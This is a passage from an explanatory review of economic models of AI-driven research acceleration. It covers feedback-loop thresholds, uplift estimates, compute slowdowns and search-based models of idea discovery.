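The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research doubts that the survey corresponds to any particular notion of uplift. Staff answered about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points cover progress only up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

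Other evidence points to a smaller gain. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI raised the value of their work. Their answers averaged 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

Making workers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need compute. Kwa notes that Anthropic, in its system card, puts its overall research uplift "well short of" twofold, which would make h less than 0.043. METR later examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. According to the website Globaia, which summarizes METR's October 2026 assessment, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between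 March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it thinks AI caused most, but not all, of the speedup.

The estimate could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily, the latest point would be worth twice the average, which is above the threshold. Applying the labor exponent of 0.55 lowers that figure to about 0.095. So even if the loop has been too weak so far, the 9% estimate gives little assurance about the next model.

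The assumed return of 1 matters just as much. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year would raise r to 2.1 and put the existing estimate of h above the threshold. But tenfold progress is consistent with θ = 6.5 only if training compute barely grew. If compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, the best models should gain about 25 index points a year, and Anthropic's took more than a year to gain 16.

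Growth in the compute that runs AI researchers instead lowers the estimate of r, because it means research effort grew more than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues leave out OpenAI's recent 100-fold increase, partly because their figure for software progress comes from 2024. Combining new input data with old output data would make r look too low.

The third input, θ, is better measured, but it measures the effect of adding training compute. It applies to algorithmic improvements only if they help equally at every scale. The relationship may also have changed. According to Epoch AI, index scores began growing faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and labs started to rely more on reinforcement learning. r is higher than assumed if labs made faster software progress, and θ is higher if the new training methods gain more points per unit of compute. Either would lower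 the threshold.

### More copies or better models

Chan and colleagues compare two ways in which better software could increase research labor after full automation. In one, every gain reduces the compute needed for inference, so a lab can run twice as many copies when A doubles. In the other, every gain goes into training a more capable model with the same compute. If effective labor rises in proportion to training efficiency, the second case gives the same equation as the first, and growth accelerates whenever r is above 1.

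Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the workforce would be at the start. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. On an AI research benchmark, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this average gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher needs no more compute to run than today's systems.

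Chan and colleagues call the proportionality in the second case "potentially questionable", and their forecast of a tenfold faster pace within a year and a half is very sensitive to it. Suppose effective labor rises as A^ω. The range that Cunningham and colleagues use for the value of a more capable copy would put ω between 1 and 2. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, ω = 2 would make each doubling take 29% as long as the one before, and the tenfold pace would arrive in about six months. At ω = 0.5, each doubling would take 24% longer than the one before, and progress would slow from the start. An estimate of r can't determine the value of ω, because ω belongs to the second step.

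A lab can of course improve both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include a separate stock of inference efficiency. Better models help researchers make inference cheaper, which pays for more AI labor, which in turn improves training. The loops add together, so the second can start an acceleration that the first is too weak to start. If r is 1 for both kinds of research and both respond to the inputs in the same way, the condition becomes:

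hθ + (elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labor) > 1

With hθ at 0.56, the second elasticity would have to exceed 0.44. By the cost-share rule, a lab would have to spend more than 44% of its research budget on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

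Adding the elasticities shows whether progress is speeding up now. Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency and capability can't make up for each other seems to conflict with this approach, but his condition applies later, after software has improved enormously and the scarcer kind of progress has become the bottleneck. A lab whose progress is speeding up now could therefore still fail to meet his condition later.

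### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

Models with a single C use one variable for both skill at improving algorithms and skill at other work. Cunningham and colleagues also try a version with two capabilities. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, and broad capability is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows steadily or even slows.

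Suppose each 1% rise in A raises A's growth rate by 0.2%, so software progress accelerates, but lowers the elasticity of broad capability with respect to A by 0.3%. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 0.1% for each 1% rise in A. After a thousandfold rise in A, A would be growing about four times as fast as at the start, and broad capability half as fast.

The gap could open because a computer can quickly check whether a training run got cheaper, but not whether a business plan was good. Better algorithms might also be enough for models to surpass people at optimization while other skills still lack training data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to mathematics, games and much of software development, where results are also easy to check.

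Progress on narrow tasks could still help in other areas. A system built to optimize benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Separating the two capabilities is therefore a simplification, and no current estimate shows how strong these spillovers are.

### Growth spurts

Here is an example of the kind of growth spurt Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI helps improve only the first, which uses 90% of the compute. If nobody improves the second, total efficiency can rise at most tenfold.

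Let β be 0.3 for the first process, and let each 1% rise in total efficiency speed up research on it by 1%. Progress then goes through these stages:

| Efficiency of the first process | Total efficiency | Growth rate of the first process, relative to the start | Growth rate of total efficiency, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.94 |

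Total efficiency grows fastest when it reaches 3.5 times its starting level. Research on the first process keeps accelerating long after that, until the process is 21 times as efficient as at the start. By then, total efficiency is growing more slowly than it did at the start, and a lab that tracked only the work AI is good at would miss this slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take few resources to verify, such as making inference faster. Testing a new architecture takes more, so AI may help less there. If AI later learned to improve that process too, another spurt of gains could follow.

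### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the same two steps but makes experiment compute, K, the only input to research. This removes the loop, since more capable AI doesn't add to research effort, so the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion. Its measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which rises by about 0.45% for each 1% rise in A × T. After a short adjustment, software efficiency grows r times as fast as K, so:

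horizon growth = 0.45 × (growth of T + r × growth of K)

A compute slowdown therefore reduces capability growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If T and K both grow half as fast, the time horizon does too. At OpenAI, total R&D compute and the time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, which implies that r is about 1.2 in this formula.

The paper tests the second step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explains 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size and training data were balanced. But the relationship levels off slightly at the top, and two families can't show whether it will hold for much larger models.

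The forecast follows OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the leveling off is real, delays are longer, with week-long tasks at 50% success delayed by seven years instead of two.

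Adding human labor to the model changes the result little. In the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The calculation gives labor a weight of about two thirds and cites Ho and Whitfill for that figure, but they give that weight to compute. With their weights, the reduction is about 47%.

AI labor would matter more, but progress would still depend on compute unless the loop were strong. With the values from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a loop strength of 0.56 makes software grow more than twice as fast as it would from the same inputs without the loop. But if growth in staff and every kind of compute halves, software growth eventually halves too. Once the loop's strength exceeds 1, software can accelerate even if the other inputs stop growing. The delays in the forecast therefore apply only while the loop's strength stays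 below 1.

### The price of the second step

A one-step Cobb-Douglas model with fixed compute requires two numbers, r and the compute weight. The two-step model replaces the weight with h and θ, and also requires an account of how both change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think θ is nearly constant, because index scores have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but they expect h to keep changing. The version with broad capability requires another elasticity and its rate of change.

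They also add an economic loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue and the lab spends it on chips and data. This loop could sustain acceleration without better algorithms, but it introduces five more elasticities, including how much revenue a given gain in capability produces. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Investors fund much of the labs' spending, though, so revenue alone doesn't determine how many chips a lab can buy.

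Labs could estimate h from the share of research spending that goes to AI researchers. Even at the top of Cunningham and colleagues' range for the value of a more capable copy, that share would have to exceed half for h to reach 0.154. They found no data on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since reported that AI agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures use customer prices, and OpenAI didn't report its spending on salaries and experiments alongside them, so outsiders still can't calculate the share.

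## Research as a search among possible ideas

Search models describe what happens inside the lab, which elasticities don't show. In these models, researchers try candidate ideas, and the state of technology is the best result they have found so far. Better results are harder to beat, so the models produce diminishing returns without assuming a difficulty exponent, β.

### Keeping the best of many trials

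*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), an early model of research as search, drew on sugarcane breeding in Barbados. Breeders there crossed plants at random, grew the seedlings and kept the best. The breeding station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928.

In the model, each trial is a random draw from a fixed distribution of yields, and farmers switch whenever a trial beats their current variety. Evenson and Kislev work through the case of an exponential distribution. If a single trial averages 1 unit above the distribution's minimum, the best of 10 averages 2.9 units above it and the best of 100 averages 5.2. Trials cost money, so yields eventually get so high that even one more trial isn't worth its cost, and the search stops for good.

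Basic research can restart the search by shifting the whole distribution of possible yields upward. If it does so at a steady pace, yields eventually rise at that pace, however many trials are run each season. Extra trials raise the level of yields but not their long-run growth rate.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled research as a search among possible ideas to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. After N independent draws from a distribution of ideas, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/N, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of record-breaking ideas per year stays the same.

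How much each record adds depends on the distribution's upper tail. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−θ), where θ is the tail index (unrelated to the θ of the two-step model). The best of N draws is roughly the x at which N × x^(−θ) = 1, which gives:

best ≈ N^(1/θ)

With a Pareto tail and θ = 3, doubling the best result takes eight times as many draws. With an exponential tail, the condition for the best result x from N draws is N × e^(−x) = 1, so x grows only as log N. Going from a thousand to a million draws makes the best result ten times as good with the Pareto tail, but only twice as good with the exponential tail.

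If each unit of research effort produces one draw, the Pareto case is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = θ, so the return to research, r, is 1/θ. An r above 1 then requires θ below 1, which means a tail so thick that the average draw is infinite. Such a tail is implausible for a single search, but software efficiency combines several searches. If a lab divides its draws equally among five parts of the training process, each with θ = 3, and the gains multiply, then r is 5/3. It would be lower if the gains partly overlapped, as Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements to language models.

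### Recipes made from old ideas

Models that treat ideas as independent draws omit that new ideas often combine old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this to crossing plant varieties. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 3% of those pairs produce a useful new idea, the total rises to about 250 ideas, which can form about 31,000 pairs. There are soon more candidates than anyone can examine, so Weitzman concludes that growth ultimately depends on the capacity to turn candidates into usable ideas.

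Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, added combinations of ingredients to Kortum's model. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes, or about a billion with 30 ingredients. If the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to n. Exponential growth in the number of ingredients then produces exponential growth in the quality of the best recipe, even without a Pareto tail.

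Patents give some evidence for choosing between the two models. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of new ideas, and US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in all. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model this rise would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, which did not happen. His own model predicts a rising flow, because each record drawn from a thin tail is only a small improvement, so growth requires more and more of them. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise. Breakthrough patents, which Jones also examined, increased more than 20-fold over a century, but were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

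Nobody can test a billion recipes, but Jones argues that people can quickly discard most of them, repeating a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream". Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, object that Jones's model still depends on evaluating every possibility. An AI lab can't do a billion training runs, so the model fits AI research only if judgment can replace nearly all of the tests.

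### Labor ranks and compute tests

A simple way to divide the two inputs in a search model is to have labor rank the candidate ideas and compute test them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 candidate ideas whose values follow a Pareto distribution with θ = 3, and enough compute to test one. A candidate picked at random has an average value of 1.5. If researchers could identify the best candidate by thought alone, its average value would be 13.5, or nine times as much. The rule N^(1/θ) approximates this ratio as ten.

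Real rankings contain errors. The next table assumes that researchers give every candidate a score and the lab tests only the one with the highest score. The correlation is between the scores and the true values, after converting both to a bell-curve scale. The other columns show the average result as a multiple of a random test:

| Correlation | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
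| 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ranking a thousand times as many candidates raises the expected result from 2.6 to 6 times that of a random test. Improving the correlation to 0.8 without adding candidates does almost as well. Extra copies of an AI researcher can lengthen the list, but only better judgment improves the correlation, so skill and numbers aren't interchangeable here. The gain also depends on the tail of the distribution. With an exponential tail starting at zero, even a perfect ranking of a million candidates gives only 14 times the result of a random test.

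When a lab can run many tests, the value of ranking candidates is easier to express as the number of tests saved. If researchers can identify the top 1% of candidates but can't rank them, each test is worth 100 tests of randomly chosen candidates. *TasteVal* measures something similar with its compute multiplier.

The Barbados station provides a rare measurement of how knowledge affects the number of tests needed for a success. In the 1930s, its breeders ran two programs side by side. The older program used random crosses and needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. In the newer one, breeders chose parents for particular traits and needed 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Better knowledge apparently made each test as productive as five to seven of the old ones. This probably overstates the effect of knowledge, because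 breeders had already been searching the older population for half a century. The rise from 1,800 to 2,700 also suggests that the easiest successes in the new population were starting to run out.

### When thinking can't help

Whether more thought can improve a ranking depends on how the candidates relate to one another. Tom Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, pictures each possible design as a place and its quality as the height of the ground there. He distinguishes three kinds of landscape:

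- On a random landscape, every height is independent of all the others. Results so far reveal nothing about untested places, so thinking is worthless beyond remembering which ones have been tried. Cunningham's examples include discovering viruses and mapping a genome.
- On a rugged landscape, nearby places have similar heights but distant ones don't. The best guess depends only on the nearest tested places, and a simple formula can make it.
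- On a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant places. A better thinker can learn more of the pattern from the same tests, as AI has done in predicting how proteins fold.

Kortum models research as independent draws from a random landscape of ideas. Cunningham points out that, taken literally, this makes a caveman as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. Jones partly answers this objection by noting that new ideas can become ingredients of later ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor.

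AI researchers reuse principles, and small experiments help predict the results of large ones, so which ideas work is surely not entirely random. But it may be effectively random in some areas. If an improvement works only at large scale for reasons nobody understands, a million AI researchers might be no better than one at predicting it.

### Testing the most promising ideas first

Agrawal and colleagues model a search in which a predictive model, human or artificial, assigns each candidate a probability of success. The lab tests the likeliest candidate first and works down the list. It stops when a test succeeds or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of testing it.

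Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $2 million. Any candidate with at least a 2% chance of success is then worth testing. If an old predictive model finds ten candidates with a 5% chance each and nothing else above 2%, the search succeeds 40% of the time and takes eight tests on average. If a better model finds ten candidates with a 10% chance each, the search succeeds 65% of the time and takes 6.5 tests on average. But better prediction can also find more candidates worth testing, so the lab may run more tests.

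Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and testing are complements, meaning that better predictions make testing capacity more valuable, and that the gains from AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity. Complementarity in this sense also holds under Cobb-Douglas, where σ equals 1, so it doesn't imply that σ is below 1.

When tests are fast, a lab can run them one at a time, stop after the first success, and use each result to improve its ranking of the remaining ideas. It loses these advantages when tests are slow, because it runs many at once. AI researchers who think very quickly would benefit most from short experiments, since they would spend most of a long one waiting.

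### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), drops the assumption that enough AI labor can find anything a human can. Improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, but an AI agent can reach only a share w near the ground. Let u be the total search effort by humans and v the total by agents, each multiplied by its speed. The share of apples still on the tree is:

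w e^(−u−v) + (1 − w) e^(−u)

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples, and humans have already picked half of the apples, evenly from all parts of the tree. Unlimited agent labor removes the remaining low apples, which cuts the share left from 50% to 20%, and the agents can't reach the rest. This is a one-time jump rather than a lasting speedup, because each hour of human work afterward removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it did before.

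If only humans have worked on the tree so far, the jump is worth the same amount of human effort however much they have already done. Cunningham and Shetty use this equivalence to measure agents. From a loose reading of the evidence, they estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on an optimization problem. Running the same agent a second time wouldn't add that much again.

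Some of the evidence comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training roughly 11% faster. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, a new optimizer invented by people cut training time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Evidence like this goes out of date quickly because better AI models can find better ideas.

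Cunningham and Shetty also let agents work on AI itself, so the apples they pick extend the reach of the next generation. Without human help, this process sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach that picking those in one extra foot of the tree raises the next generation's reach by more than a foot. An explosion could therefore start and then stop at a sparse part of the tree. The model leaves out experiment compute, so agents stall only when they can't think of new ideas. A shortage of chips would limit them further.

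### Nearby or distant combinations

Labor can also change which ideas a lab tries. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI helps with all combinations, but most with distant ones, so one might expect it to lead firms to choose more distant ones.

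Competition can discourage radical research, because a firm profits from an innovation only until a rival replaces it. AI helps the rivals too, and a radical discovery gives them more to build on. In the main simulation, firms combine more distant ideas as AI takes over more research tasks, until it does about 80% of them. Beyond that, firms shift back toward safer combinations, although the growth rate of knowledge keeps rising because discoveries are more frequent. With larger gains from distant ideas, stronger spillovers and less crowding among researchers, the shift begins at about 25%, and the growth rate starts to fall at about 70%.

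These percentages come from illustrative parameters, so they aren't forecasts. The result also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries create more opportunities for rivals. Without it, more automation never makes research less bold. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, models by the economist Joshua Gans have the opposite order, with moderately capable AI favoring incremental work and only highly capable AI favoring novelty. In the data they cite, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5%.

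AI labs copy one another quickly, so the competitive pressure in the model seems relevant to them. A lab with nearly free labor might use it to make thousands of small, safe improvements. But the model doesn't include compute for experiments, and a lab short of chips might prefer testing a few bold ideas to testing many small improvements.

### Free labor compared with the CES ceiling

With compute fixed, unlimited labor has very different effects in these models:

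| Model | Effect of unlimited labor |
|---|---|
| CES with σ below 1 | Research speeds up to a fixed multiple of today's pace |
| Random landscape | None |
| Ranking that can narrow the field only so far | Each test becomes worth a fixed number of today's tests |
| Ranking an ever longer list, with a Pareto tail | No limit, but slow gains if the ranking is noisy |
| Apple-picking, with copies of one model | A one-time gain, then nothing until a better model arrives |

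The third row is closest to the CES ceiling. If today's researchers pick from the top 10% of candidates and no amount of thought could narrow the field beyond the top 1%, unlimited labor makes each test worth ten of today's. A CES function with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.3 has the same ceiling. With unlimited compute and fixed labor, however, the CES function also caps research effort at ten times today's level, whereas in the search model more tests always add to research effort. Ranking is therefore a reason to use the asymmetric formula K^q × M(L), in which only labor's contribution is capped.

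Adding copies of an AI agent helps less in the apple-picking model than under any CES function. A lab at the CES ceiling still works at several times its old pace, but in the apple-picking model the agents' own contribution eventually falls to zero, and running a thousand times as many agents only makes that happen sooner.

### Data that would tell the models apart

Labs could estimate the tail from their own experiment logs, as long as the logs include failures. Published papers can't show the tail because they mostly report successes. With a Pareto tail and θ = 3, the gain exceeded by one experiment in 1,000 is 2.2 times the gain exceeded by one in 100, which is 2.2 times the gain exceeded by one in ten. With an exponential tail, the three gains are evenly spaced.

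Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in 700 tries, even though he had already tuned the program by hand. A single undirected search is the wrong model for this result, because 700 independent draws from a fixed distribution should set only about seven records, whatever the distribution's tail. Either the agent's search was well directed or, more likely, many of its changes affected separate parts of the program and their gains added up.

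A lab could measure the value of ranking by having AI researchers predict the results of experiments before running them. It would have to test a random sample of the candidates, because testing only the favorites would hide the good ideas that the ranking missed. The lab could then repeat the exercise with ten times as much thinking to see whether extra labor improves the correlation between predictions and results. If it doesn't, more thinking about those candidates can't replace tests.

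The leveling off in METR's test fits the apple-picking model but doesn't rule out other explanations. A lab whose agents stall could look for the cause by giving some of them more compute for experiments and replacing others with a newer model on the old compute budget. If extra compute restarts progress, experiments were the bottleneck. If only the newer model does, the old agents had run out of ideas they could find, and more copies of them wouldn't have helped.
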